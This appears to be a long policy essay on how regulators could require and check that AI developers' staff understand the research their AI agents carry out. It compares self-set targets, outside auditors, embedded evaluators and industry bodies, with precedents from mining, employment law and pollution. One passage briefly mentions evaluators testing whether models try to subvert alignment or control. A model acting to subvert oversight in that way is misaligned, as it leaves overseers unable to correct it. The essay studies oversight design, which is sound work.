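According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers' existing frameworks differ in their risk thresholds, in how often developers test their models and in what they promise to do about danger. Some commit to deleting a model's weights if necessary, while others would only pause development. Supporters of developer-written targets see this variety as an advantage, because a regulator can use the best developer's practice as evidence of what the others could do.

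Braithwaite reports that Westmoreland Coal had 21 injuries that led to missed workdays for every 200,000 hours worked in its underground mines, whereas United States Steel had 3. Five of the twenty largest coal producers had fewer than 6, which showed that such a rate was achievable. A regulator could therefore refuse to approve any company's rules unless it expected them to bring the rate below 6, without needing to know the best way to run a mine.

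An injury means much the same thing at every mine, but a 90% pass rate in an examination may only mean that the questions were easy. Developers would therefore have to use the same examination, which is consistent with Bodkin and colleagues' view that the standard of comprehension should not vary between organisations. Developers could still set their own targets for how many teams to examine, which systems to cover and how quickly to fix a gap in understanding.

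Comparison can also give a developer a reason to hold back, if the regulator raises the developer's target every time its staff do well. The regulator could instead base each developer's minimum on the other developers' results, so that no company could lower its own minimum by doing badly. But with only a few large developers, all of them might realise that they benefit if none of them does too well.

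### If developers promise very little

The most direct objection is that a developer will write a target it already meets. Braithwaite expects company lawyers to go over the rules far more carefully than any official, and to slip in provisions whose implications the agency misses. He admits he has no fully satisfactory answer. He suspects that companies would find their own simple rules no easier to evade than complex government ones, but only experience could settle the question.

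One safeguard is a heavier penalty for having no target than for breaking one. Let N be the penalty for having no target, B the penalty for breaking one, and q the chance that a developer breaks its target and has to pay. Writing a target is the cheaper choice if

qB < N

Because q cannot exceed 1, this always holds when N is larger than B. Even a developer that was certain to break its target and be caught would do better to write one. If it could break the target several times, N would have to exceed the total penalty for those breaches. This gives developers a reason to write a target, but they could also avoid N by writing a trivial one.

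Publishing targets puts some pressure on developers that set trivial ones, because journalists, rivals and a company's own researchers could see that it had promised less than others. Smaller developers could also copy a good target instead of writing a poor one. However, readers may not recognise a weak target written in technical language, and a company that cares more about beating its rivals than about its reputation can ignore criticism.

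The regulator's power to reject a target is therefore the essential safeguard, because it lets officials demand more from a developer before an accident. The other two measures support this power by ensuring that officials have a draft to judge and that outsiders can criticise it. No current frontier AI law clearly gives regulators the power to reject a target.

### What has to be true

The case for self-set targets shares several assumptions with Schuett and colleagues' proposal to start with broad principles under close supervision and add more specific rules over time. Both depend on the assumptions that many safety practices are still new, that developers are best placed to improve them, that developers' incentives differ from the public interest and that regulators have limited expertise. These are plausible for human understanding. Both also depend on regulators being better at judging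 a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, which is less certain here. Nobody has shown that officials can tell from a target for understanding whether it will keep staff able to catch errors, as an engineer can tell from a plan for supporting a mine roof whether the roof will hold. Comparing the target with those of other developers would help officials only if at least one of those developers had set a demanding target.

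The regulator would also need to see both the promises and the examination results, which would have to come from a test that the developer could not make easier. Finally, developers must still employ people who understand the research well enough to write a serious target and check whether colleagues meet it. That will become harder to guarantee as agents do more of the work.

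## The case that they would entrench developers' control over what counts as understanding

A developer could follow every step of Braithwaite's model and still end up deciding what the law means by "adequate understanding". Officials would begin with the developer's draft, learn about the research from its staff and judge the results of a test it had helped design. Critics fear the law would then approve whatever level of understanding the industry already has.

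### What Braithwaite conceded

Braithwaite accepted in 1982 that companies might find it easier to capture an agency that approves rules one company at a time. National campaigners are more likely to fight a lax national pollution standard than a lax permit for one factory. He replied that local people sometimes have more at stake. Miners, for example, had protested against the roof plans for their own mines and forced federal officials to reverse their approval.

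Those miners worked under the roofs in question. The people a poorly understood AI model might harm could live anywhere and cannot inspect its training code. Public-interest groups could speak for them, as Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, but would need their own experts.

A second worry was that the law would lose moral force if every company wrote its own rules. Braithwaite thought this depended on how firmly agencies insisted that every company's rules include certain absolute standards. This reply is weak when applied to human understanding, because nobody has yet written an absolute standard of it for an agency to insist on.

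He admitted that there could be "no satisfactory answer" to the worry that companies would write rules to evade the law's purpose, but pointed out that businesses also influence government rules. A former president of the American drug manufacturers' association recalled commenting on 60 proposed regulations over three or four years. At least a third never appeared in final form, and the rest all included a significant part of the association's suggestions. The fair comparison is therefore between rules companies write and rules they heavily influence. Officials need expertise to resist companies in either case.

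Readers of Braithwaite's early drafts worried most about the compliance group inside the company. Managers who cannot overrule it openly can still cut its budget, refuse its travel requests or give it bad offices. Braithwaite replied that he had seen tough compliance groups win many internal disputes at drug companies. A company president had little reason to overrule them, because one batch of a drug mattered little at that level and the blame for injured customers would be serious. But at an AI developer, the compliance group might hold up the most important product of the year.

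### How companies' practices become the law

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman developed a theory of how companies can shape a law without lobbying for it or openly breaking it. She called the process legal endogeneity, because the law takes its meaning from the organisations it is supposed to control. Her main example was the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned employment discrimination but did not say which policies or offices an employer needed in order to comply. Employers responded by creating antidiscrimination policies, equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures.

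*The endogeneity of legal regulation* (1999) traces what happened next with grievance procedures. Professionals promoted them as a way to comply, and employers adopted them to reduce costs and show respect for the law. Courts then adjusted their idea of fairness to include these procedures.

Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They looked for "deference", where a judge treated the existence of a policy or procedure as a sign that the employer had not discriminated, without seriously examining whether it worked. Deference increased over time. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, report that it appeared in 20% to 30% of district court opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999. In the appeals courts, it appeared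 in no opinions before 1980 and in almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

One case they describe shows how far a court could defer to an employer's policy. An employee said that her supervisor had harassed her, and her employer pointed to its complaints procedure. The procedure required her to complain first to her immediate supervisor, the man she was accusing, and did not promise to protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged these defects but ruled for the employer, saying that "any reasonable policy will do".

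Krieger and colleagues' estimates imply that an employee's odds of winning anything were about two thirds lower for each structure a judge deferred to without examining it. The odds were about 70% lower when a judge examined a structure and found it adequate, so an unexamined structure helped employers almost as much as one found adequate. Judges may sometimes have decided for the employer first and cited the structure afterwards. But the pattern also held among opinions by the same judge, and it was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees.

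For AI, the most important finding by Edelman and colleagues is that judges were most likely to defer when the people suing lacked clout and when the judges had to rule on something they could not observe, such as an employer's intentions. Staff understanding is equally hard to observe, so a judge or official who cannot tell whether researchers understand their code may accept a 95% pass rate in the company's examination programme as evidence that they do.

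The same research contains a reply. Employees were far more likely to win when judges examined a structure and found it inadequate. In one case, a power company said that its rule against employing relatives had prevented it from promoting a woman. She won after the court found that the company had often ignored the rule for men and that her promotion would not have broken it. Krieger and colleagues also cite evidence that employers promoted more women and members of minorities to management when they had to answer for specific goals and timetables, while diversity training achieved little. A target for understanding, with penalties attached, would resemble those goals. But checking a claim about understanding takes more expertise than counting the women in management. The official has to know the research, so this reply depends on a regulator with its own experts.

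### Cosmetic compliance

The law professor Kimberly Krawiec puts more emphasis on deliberate pretence. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), she argues that companies can easily copy the outward signs of an effective compliance programme, and that courts and regulators struggle to tell whether a programme works. A company can therefore earn lenient treatment without changing its conduct. Honest companies have to pay for the same programmes, because courts may treat them harshly if they have none. Krawiec counts Ayres and Braithwaite's responsive regulation among the approaches that underestimate this danger.

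Her evidence includes studies of corporate ethics codes and diversity training. More than 90% of Fortune 500 companies reported having an ethics code, but when a researcher interviewed 57 employees of four large Canadian companies, they overwhelmingly said that their company's code had not changed what they did, and some had never looked at it. A review of twenty studies of diversity training found that it often made people more aware of the issues, but found little evidence that it changed their attitudes or behaviour.

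The third kind is the compliance programme that American sentencing guidelines recommend and that can earn a convicted company a lighter penalty. Krawiec found only three large studies of whether these programmes prevent lawbreaking, and none showed that they do. In the most recent, companies with more of the recommended features had more wilful and repeated violations of workplace safety law. The researchers speculated that some companies used the programmes to hide managers' involvement or to reduce their liability. Another possible explanation is that companies with bad records adopt programmes after regulators catch them.

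Krawiec describes the evidence as mixed and does not claim that every form of shared regulation must fail. Coglianese points to peer-reviewed research showing that meta-regulation can work. The laws Krawiec studied reward a company for having a programme, whereas Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation would punish it for breaking its own rules. A regulator could use planted flaws to test whether a programme works, but it would need experts to design flaws that a competent researcher ought to find.

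In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people in the United States who had recently worked on AI ethics in technology companies. Many had introduced documents, tools and review procedures, but they had little authority over products. They made the most progress on concerns they could present as legal compliance or product quality, and struggled to get action on others. A legal target could therefore strengthen the position of staff who want colleagues to understand more, as Ahlawat and colleagues suggest future regulation might, but it could also make it harder for them to ask for anything beyond the target.

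### How a developer's definition could become the legal one

Nobody can observe this process in AI research yet, but the employment cases suggest how it might go.

First, the developer defines understanding by choosing which work the target covers and how much staff must know about it. Even a careful outside proposal can leave the industry in control of that definition. Bodkin and colleagues would not expect staff to have a better understanding of models' inner workings than "prevails in the industry". This is sensible while nobody can fully explain a model. But if models became more complicated and the whole industry understood them less, the standard would fall too.

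The developer then builds the measure by writing or helping to revise the grading rules, and it may provide the software that auditors use. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 71 people audited generative AI with and without AI agents. The agents helped them find more faults and explore more widely, but the auditors often accepted the agents' assessments and draft reports with little change. If a developer supplied such a tool, the developer's idea of a good answer could end up in an independent auditor's report.

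The developer also trains the assessors. Bodkin and colleagues propose that auditors learn about the company much as new researchers do. This can help auditors ask better questions, but it also teaches them what people there consider it normal not to know. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the organisations that verify developers' claims may not be able to afford to criticise them, because there are only a few leading developers and these organisations mostly depend on their voluntary cooperation.

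Auditors would also rely on the developer's own records of decisions, code changes and conversations with agents, and most of the warning signs that Bodkin and colleagues suggest tracking require internal data. If the company changes a definition, outsiders may be unable to tell whether better results reflect better understanding. Watchorn and Frederiksen of Electronic Frontiers Australia raise this problem about Google's 2025 revision of a cybersecurity threshold.

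After a few years, one developer's definition could become the industry norm. Smaller companies would copy it to save effort, and law firms would recommend it as the safe choice. Auditors would reuse the same questions from one developer to the next.

In the last step, the norm becomes the legal standard. An official deciding whether a new target is good enough will compare it with the ones already approved. A judge who wants to know what a reasonable developer does will ask expert witnesses, many of whom will have worked for developers. The definition would then have legal authority, although nobody had shown that people who meet it can catch dangerous errors.

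A regulator could interrupt this process at several points, most easily by limiting the developer's influence over auditors. Bodkin and colleagues suggest mandatory outside audits in which the developer cannot choose the auditor, and an agency could assign auditors without knowing much about AI research. It would need that knowledge to write or correct the definition of understanding, and it would have to act before the industry settled on a definition of its own.

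### An invented example: leaving out the work that would fail

A developer can improve its results without cheating in any examination. Suppose its staff complete 1,000 pieces of research in a quarter and cannot adequately explain 100 of them. If auditors examine 22 of the 1,000 at random, they have about a 90% chance of finding at least one that the staff cannot adequately explain.

The developer then revises its target to cover only work that a person designed, and leaves out experiments that agents started on their own. Its argument is that nobody can be expected to explain a design choice that no person made. The change removes 500 pieces of work, including 90 of the 100 that would fail. Of the 500 that remain, 10 would fail, or 2%. The chance of finding at least one is now:

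1 − 0.98²² ≈ 36%

| | Pieces of work | Would fail | Chance that 22 random audits find a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 90% |
| Covered by the new target | 500 | 10 (2%) | 36% |
| Left out | 500 | 90 (18%) | 99%, if anyone audited it |

The staff understand as much as they did before, but the developer will probably report no failures for the quarter. Auditors would need 114 examinations instead of 22 to regain a 90% chance of finding a failure. The target also leaves out the work that people understand least.

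A legislature could prevent this by defining what counts as a piece of research. The definition Bodkin and colleagues use would include the agents' experiments, because it does not depend on how much of the work AI did. Auditors could also choose their samples from the developer's records of computing power, since developers already track projects that use a lot of it. It takes little expertise to notice that half of the computing power went to work outside the target, but much more to judge a technical argument for leaving that work out, particularly if the developer removes several small categories over several years.

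### A reason to promise less

California's penalties already give companies a reason to prefer vague promises. As Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) points out, a company could even say in effect that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. The same incentive can lead a conscientious developer to set a lower numerical target.

In another invented case, staff can explain 80% of their work and an auditor examines 22 random pieces each quarter. If the developer promises at least 17 passes, or 77%, which is slightly less than its staff normally achieve, it would still break the promise in about 27% of quarters, just because the auditor happened to pick more of the difficult cases. If it promises only 14 passes, or 64%, it would break the promise in about 2% of quarters. With a penalty of $1 million per breach, the lower promise reduces the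 expected penalty from about $270,000 a quarter to about $20,000. A company lawyer would recommend promising 14, and anyone comparing published targets would conclude that 64% is a normal level of understanding.

Braithwaite answers that the agency can refuse the lower promise and the legislature can set a minimum. The agency could confidently refuse only if it knew that staff usually managed 80%, so it would need past results from a test it trusted and people able to interpret them. A legislature would need similar evidence and advice to choose a sensible minimum.

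The law could also reduce the incentive to set easy targets by punishing a developer for failing to fix gaps in understanding rather than for finding them. An ambitious target would then carry less legal risk, and a regulator would need little technical knowledge to check whether the company had missed a repair deadline. But if releases had to wait for the repairs, as Bodkin and colleagues propose, delays could cost far more than $1 million, so the developer would still have a reason to prefer a target that its staff rarely missed.

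### A met target as a defence in court

After an accident, having met a target could help a developer defend itself. American employment law shows how this can happen. Krawiec describes two 1998 Supreme Court decisions that let employers defend themselves against some harassment claims by showing that they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the help available. In 1999 the Court also allowed employers to avoid punitive damages for discrimination by their managers if they had made good-faith efforts to comply with the law.

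Some lower courts went further and treated a policy and a complaints procedure as enough to show reasonable care. One employer won with an anti-harassment policy, a complaints procedure that the employee had not used and a two-hour training session. In another case, an employee had complained informally to three managers, but the court held that the company did not know about the harassment because she had not used the official channel.

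Suppose a model causes serious harm and the victims sue its developer for negligence. The developer could tell the jury that its staff had passed every examination and that a public agency had approved its target for human understanding. This might persuade the jury even if the error came from work that the target left out. The victims could then be worse off than if the developer had never had a target.

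Courts do not have to accept such a defence. Krawiec notes that many courts found employers' procedures inadequate as proof of good faith, and that the Supreme Court never said policies alone were sufficient in harassment cases. A legislature could also state that meeting a target does not prove reasonable care, just as following the EU Code is not conclusive proof of compliance with the AI Act. This would not require an expert regulator. It would also do little to weaken developers' incentives, because a law that requires them to have a target does not need to reward them for it. But juries might still hear evidence about the examinations, and victims would have to find experts to explain why the target was too low.

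## The case for standards set or judged by outsiders

A developer probably knows better than anyone how its researchers can keep up with the agents they supervise. That is a good reason to let it choose its own methods, but a much weaker reason to let it set the standard for how much its researchers must understand or judge whether they meet that standard. Several proposals for governing frontier AI would have someone else set the standard, judge compliance, or both. Most deal with AI safety in general, so applying them to human understanding takes some extrapolation.

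| Design | Who sets the level | Who judges | Who pays | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory minimum | A federal regulator | Government examiners, later with private help | The government, and later also developers through a public fund | The government, but a court must agree to extend the order beyond 72 hours |
| Licensed private regulators | The government, by setting outcomes | The private regulators | Developers, as customers | The private regulator, if release requires its approval |
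| Opt-in certification | Private bodies that the government authorises | The same bodies | Presumably developers, since the bodies compete partly on cost | Nobody, but a developer can lose its legal protection |
| Embedded auditors | Mostly the developer | Outside experts working inside the company | Unsettled | The developer |
| Supervised industry body | The industry body, with an agency's approval | The body's own examiners | Sellers of computing power, through a levy | The industry body or the agency |

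### A public minimum that can rise

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) faulted SB 53 for weak verification and argued in 2025 that a federal copy would be hard to correct. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can update its AI law when needed, but Congress can take years to amend a law even with general agreement on the change. ARI also objected that SB 53 doesn't require developers to reduce catastrophic risks they find in their own models.

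ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes an alternative in which developers would still write and publish their own frameworks, but a federal regulator would set a minimum for all of them. Each framework would have to cover five areas of risk, including automated AI research, and state when the company would stop development or deployment. The regulator would consider developers' published commitments, government analysis, independent research and the results of past examinations when setting the minimum, and would review it on a fixed cycle. Advances in safety might justify looser technical rules, but the regulator could never let the margin of safety shrink.

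Under ARI's proposal, government examiners would check both whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework meets the minimum. Private verifiers might eventually help with the first check, but the government could never delegate the second. An Illinois auditor will mainly check whether the developer follows its framework.

ARI also comes close to regulating human understanding. Every quarter, developers would report how much of their research they had automated and what share of the agents' output a person had examined. They would describe their human review against a test of meaningful oversight, with conditions including:

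- whether people can and do intervene before an AI's output enters the wider research;
- whether the volume and speed of output let a supervisor properly assess each distinct action;
- whether the supervisor has enough information and resources to verify that the system is safe;
- whether review procedures give people real control over the AI's decisions.

No large developer could meet the condition about volume if it were applied literally. If each of Anthropic's 30,000 or so agents took only one action an hour and a person needed five minutes to assess each action, reviewing a single day's actions would take 7,500 people working eight hours each. The regulator would have to decide which actions people may leave to software, and that decision would largely set the required level of understanding.

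The conditions also cover only whether a supervisor could understand the work, not whether the supervisor does. Someone with plenty of time and information can still approve code without understanding it. But because the minimum covers automated research, the regulator could add an examination of staff. Developers would have less reason to hide poor results than if they were fined for missing targets, since ARI would not penalise a truthful disclosure by itself.

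In an emergency, senior officials could halt a model's development, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. A team's failure to explain its code would rarely meet that standard. Such a failure could matter more under the ordinary rules ARI proposes, which would halt further development or deployment while a developer and the regulator disputed whether a safeguard was adequate. ARI has also criticised a bill by Representatives Trahan and Obernolte for letting developers use their own cost-benefit analysis to decide whether to release a high-risk model.

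The government has already stopped releases without any such standard. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, reports that the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable a model called Fable 5, and later lifted the controls after informal negotiations.

A regulator can set a sensible minimum only if it employs people who understand frontier research. The cost of hiring them is manageable. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that 22 examinations a quarter would take two full-time auditors, which implies 20 auditors for ten developers. At $1 million a year each, Thomas's benchmark for good AI engineers, they would cost $20 million a year. But Thomas says that in practice Congress does not let civil servants earn that much. ARI suggests using the special hiring and pay powers of a national laboratory, and expects the number of examiners to become a constraint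 before their competence does. That seems optimistic when the few companies being regulated are competing for the same people.

Political control is another risk. Thomas notes that the president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. A rule against lowering the minimum would offer some protection, but an administration could still decline to raise or enforce it.

### Private verifiers and the temptation to be lenient

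Governments could avoid much of this hiring by licensing private organisations to do the regulating. Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who later helped to design comprehension audits, described such a system in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). The government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators to achieve them. Each developer buys the services of one of these regulators, which devises its own methods and regulates the developer directly. The private regulators compete for customers, but not on how well they achieve the public's goals, and the government monitors whether they achieve them.

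Hadfield and Clark, in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), do not expect such markets to work in all circumstances. Human understanding is a hard case because the government must name an outcome it can check. It could require staff to catch 90% of the serious flaws that an examiner plants in their agents' code, and leave private regulators to work out how. But to know whether a private regulator's results were valid, officials would need their own supply of well-designed flaws. Thomas makes this criticism of regulatory markets in general in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026), arguing that the government would have to develop and run its own tests, duplicating the work it meant to hand over.

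*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme. A developer that joined could choose among competing private bodies, each authorised and overseen by the government, and would have to meet a higher standard of care than the law otherwise requires. In return, it would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Ball prefers to certify the whole company, including its research practices and internal processes, because models change almost weekly. This would allow a certifier to examine staff. The legal protection would not cover harm caused by a developer's own agents acting without a customer, so the developer would still have a financial reason to understand them. ARI would not give developers even this limited legal protection for passing an examination.

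Both systems let a developer choose who judges it. Suppose staff cannot adequately explain 10% of their work and a verifier examines 22 random pieces each quarter. A strict verifier that recognises 90% of the failures it examines has about an 87% chance of recording at least one, while a lenient verifier that recognises only 20% has about a 36% chance. If a quarter with any recorded failure costs the developer $10 million in delays, hiring the lenient verifier saves it about $5 million a quarter on average. The lenient verifier may be honest but have examiners who ask fewer follow-up questions.

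Ball's plan includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom. As Thomas describes it, if one member has a safety failure, the government can withdraw its approval of the whole private body, and all the members then lose their protection. Careful developers therefore have a reason to avoid lax bodies. Thomas objects that Ball would also allow bodies with only a few members, who would face little peer pressure. The threat of losing approval is weaker still for human understanding, because a gap in understanding may cause no visible failure for years.

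ARI proposes more direct safeguards for when private verifiers are ready to help. Developers would pay them through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. The cap could not be very low, because a verifier working equally for five developers would earn 20% of its revenue from each. In the final phase, the developer would choose one verifier and the government would assign another. If the strict and lenient verifiers in the example examined the same 88 pieces of work over a year, the strict one would record about eight failures and the lenient one about two. A difference of that size would prompt the regulator to investigate. The government would also keep doing some examinations itself, so that its staff could tell which verifier was right.

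### Auditors inside the company

A verifier who tests a finished model for a few weeks learns little about the people who built it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) defines levels of assurance by how long auditors stay and what they can see. At the first level, auditors typically spend a few weeks testing one system with limited non-public information. At the second, they spend months with the company, interview staff, and see internal documents and records of how it allocates computing power. At the third, they stay for years, can inspect models from the inside, and may examine any area of concern. There is also a stricter fourth level.

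Bodkin and colleagues think the second level is enough for comprehension audits, but Brundage and colleagues intend the interviews at that level to show how a company's processes work in practice rather than what its staff understand.

Access of this kind recently became more realistic. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". These evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun receiving this access.

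OpenAI has moved more cautiously. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names four partners: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers say the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but agrees that they will not have an employee's access.

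The auditors depend on the company they audit, which decides whom to admit and what they may see, and can decline to invite them back. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted an October review by METR staff, but removed nothing. Anthropic did redact evidence in a later assessment, but METR had secured the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Apollo Research negotiated a similar right to explain the limits of its work at OpenAI. With these disclosures, readers can tell that something is missing but still cannot assess the missing material.

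Terms that suit a test of models may also weaken a test of people. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a security flaw that an attacker could exploit. But if a team cannot explain its code, it could study during the delay, and the company could then announce that it had solved the problem. The assessors' report would need to record what the team knew on the day of the examination.

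Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. But those supervisors answer to a public authority, and the bank cannot dismiss them. ARI's blueprint is closer to the banking model, because it would give a government team standing access to each developer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, now wants legislation to cover both auditing and embedded evaluators, which could remove the developer's power to end the arrangement. Who set the terms would also matter, and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that governments and industry set the standards for evaluators together.

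Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company understands. That makes the company's understanding the benchmark, so the gap would also close if its staff came to understand less.

### An industry body under government supervision

Another proposal would have developers write binding rules together. It is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Brokers have to join, and their industry pays for it. Google and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, each proposed a version for AI in mid-2026. Tabassi and Duffy report in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the White House was reviewing another, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent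 had helped develop. They think such a body could be a reasonable answer to a real coordination problem.

Thomas gives the most detailed design. Independent members would outnumber industry members on the body's board by two or three, and would need support from both groups to be elected. A government agency would have to approve every new rule. It could order the body to propose a rule by a deadline, and write its own if the response was inadequate. The body would examine developers throughout a model's life, and even models for internal use would have to pass safety tests. A levy on companies that sell computing power would pay for staff, so that no single developer could threaten the budget.

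This design would supply the government approval that California's law lacks. American constitutional doctrine requires that approval before a private body's rules can bind companies. The design would also keep a careful developer from being at a disadvantage against careless rivals, since all of them would face the same rule.

Thomas expects rivalry between developers to prevent lax enforcement, because a given rule burdens some more than others and those it burdens least will want it enforced. Rules on human understanding may be an exception. Every developer gains speed when staff spend less time studying what agents have done, so all of them might prefer a low standard. The independent members would have to resist pressure for one while relying on technical committees that include staff on loan from developers. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, while Thomas expects an AI body to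 have perhaps a dozen, each with far more influence.

The Cato Institute worries about the opposite danger, that the body would have too much power. If developers needed its certification to release a model, the body could stop a company from selling its product by expelling the company or withholding approval. A vague standard for human understanding would add to this danger, because rivals could use it against a newcomer with unfamiliar research methods.

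### Examining people, as other professions do

Thomas also suggests that the staff who sign off safety evaluations could need a licence from the industry body. Outside examinations are already an ordinary requirement in other industries where one person's ignorance could hurt many others. Bodkin and colleagues point to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactor operators and publishes standards for their examinations, and to the Federal Aviation Administration's certification standards for pilots. A power company therefore cannot decide on its own that its reactor operators know enough.

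The comparison is limited because, as Bodkin and colleagues note, regulators in these fields certify people's understanding of engineered systems that work on well-understood principles. Nobody could yet pass a similar exam on the inner workings of a large AI model, though questions about code, experimental design or research decisions usually have answers.

The questions would also be harder to prepare. A reactor changes slowly, so examiners can refine their questions over many candidates. An AI research team may work on software that exists nowhere else and looks different a month later, so its examiners would need to study each project afresh, as they would in a comprehension audit. A general licence could show that a researcher is competent, but not that they read each change before approving it.

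### Fixing the level too early

Any outside standard could become outdated. Ball gives the example of rules for AI models that applied only above a certain amount of training computation. These rules failed to cover early "reasoning" models, which were plainly among the most advanced. A standard for human understanding could become outdated just as quickly if researchers found better ways to follow their agents' work.

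ARI's rule that safety margins may never shrink could make such a mistake harder to correct. Suppose the regulator requires teams to pass 80% of oral examinations, then learns that planted flaws are a better test of whether staff can catch dangerous errors. If staff find only 60% of the flaws, requiring 60% on the new test might still protect the public better than requiring 80% on the old one. But the regulator would have to prove this with very little data before it could switch. ARI's scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, but research methods could change many times before then.

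Ball would let several private bodies try different approaches, which reduces the risk of locking in a bad standard but lets developers look for the easiest standard. FINRA can revise a single set of rules quickly because minor changes take effect immediately, and the government then has 60 days to reverse them. But a new pass mark for human understanding would not be a minor change, and an industry body should not be able to lower a pass mark without prior approval.

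A legislature could also decide who judges before it decides what level of understanding to require. It could require developers to admit examiners they did not choose, let those examiners pick the work to be examined and publish the results, and wait a year or two before setting a pass mark. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot that would likewise begin without binding restrictions on development. Until the pass mark came into force, however, a developer could release a model that its own staff had failed to explain.

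## What happened when other industries wrote their own rules

Supporters and critics of developer-written targets disagree about whether firms behave better when the law makes them write their own rules. Coal mines, chemical plants, banks and aircraft makers have all been under some version of that duty. The results range from modest improvement to disaster, and they depend heavily on whether the firm chose only its safety precautions or also how its safety was measured.

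### Mine plans, flight plans and oil spills

A 1977 federal law let American mining companies ask to replace a safety standard with one of their own if it would protect miners at least as well. Braithwaite reports that by 1982 the Mine Safety and Health Administration had granted about 600 requests and had spent roughly three person-days on each. Companies also wrote their own plans for supporting mine roofs, whose collapse was the leading cause of fatal accidents. Federal regulations set criteria for seven types of roof support, which gave officials a standard to compare each plan with. A company that wanted to do something else had to convince the agency's district manager that its method was as safe.

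Approval soon became routine. About 90% of companies' plans for controlling dust were questionnaires that the agency supplied and the company filled in. Most companies were hardly writing their own rules, because the agency had already decided which questions mattered. That may be sensible for a familiar hazard like dust, but an agency can't write a good questionnaire about a hazard it does not yet understand.

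Routine approval is most dangerous when an unusual case looks ordinary. Braithwaite expected aviation authorities to approve rules for common routes, such as New York to London, almost automatically, and hoped they would study unusual routes with great care. In 1979 an Air New Zealand sightseeing flight crashed into Mount Erebus in Antarctica, killing all 257 people aboard. Braithwaite blames the crash partly on officials' failure to give that route the special scrutiny it needed.

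Braithwaite's evidence on mines comes mainly from interviews with officials, who had reasons to think well of their own programme. He does not compare injuries before and after companies began writing plans, or between mines with strong plans and mines with weak ones. One coal mining official told him that the last four major American mining disasters "could be attributed to a weak plan". Braithwaite takes the remark as a reason to focus regulation on the whole plan. But if the agency had approved those plans, the remark is also evidence that approval did not keep weak plans out.

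The rules on oil spills are a closer precedent for California's AI law. Companies that produced, distributed or stored oil had to write a plan for preventing spills and get a professional engineer to certify it. They faced penalties of $5,000 a day for departing from the plan, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviewed it only after a spill. Braithwaite does not say whether the plans prevented any spills.

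### Planning laws and toxic chemicals

The best evidence that a duty to plan can improve conduct comes from American factories. During the 1990s, fourteen states had laws that required plants using toxic chemicals to study how they could use or release less. The laws generally let the plants choose which measures to take. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compares plants covered by these laws with plants that were not, using records from just over 31,000 manufacturing plants.

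Releases of toxic chemicals fell further at the plants that had to plan. These plants were also more likely to take steps to reduce pollution at its source, according to a summary of the research published by the EPA. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* reaches a similar conclusion using differences in when states adopted their pollution-prevention programmes. It finds strong evidence that such programmes can affect releases.

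Neither study is a randomised experiment. States that pass planning laws may differ from other states in ways that also reduce pollution, such as having more active environmental groups. The plants also reported their own releases to the federal Toxics Release Inventory. A plant could look cleaner by keeping its use of a chemical just below the reporting threshold, so Bennear also examined whether plants covered by the laws reported fewer chemicals.

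Two features of these laws probably helped. A plant that wastes less of a chemical buys less of it, so some of the reductions the public wanted also saved the company money. Plants also couldn't redefine what counted as a reduction, even though they chose how to achieve it, because chemicals were measured by weight, which is the same in every state.

### When firms keep a promise to police themselves

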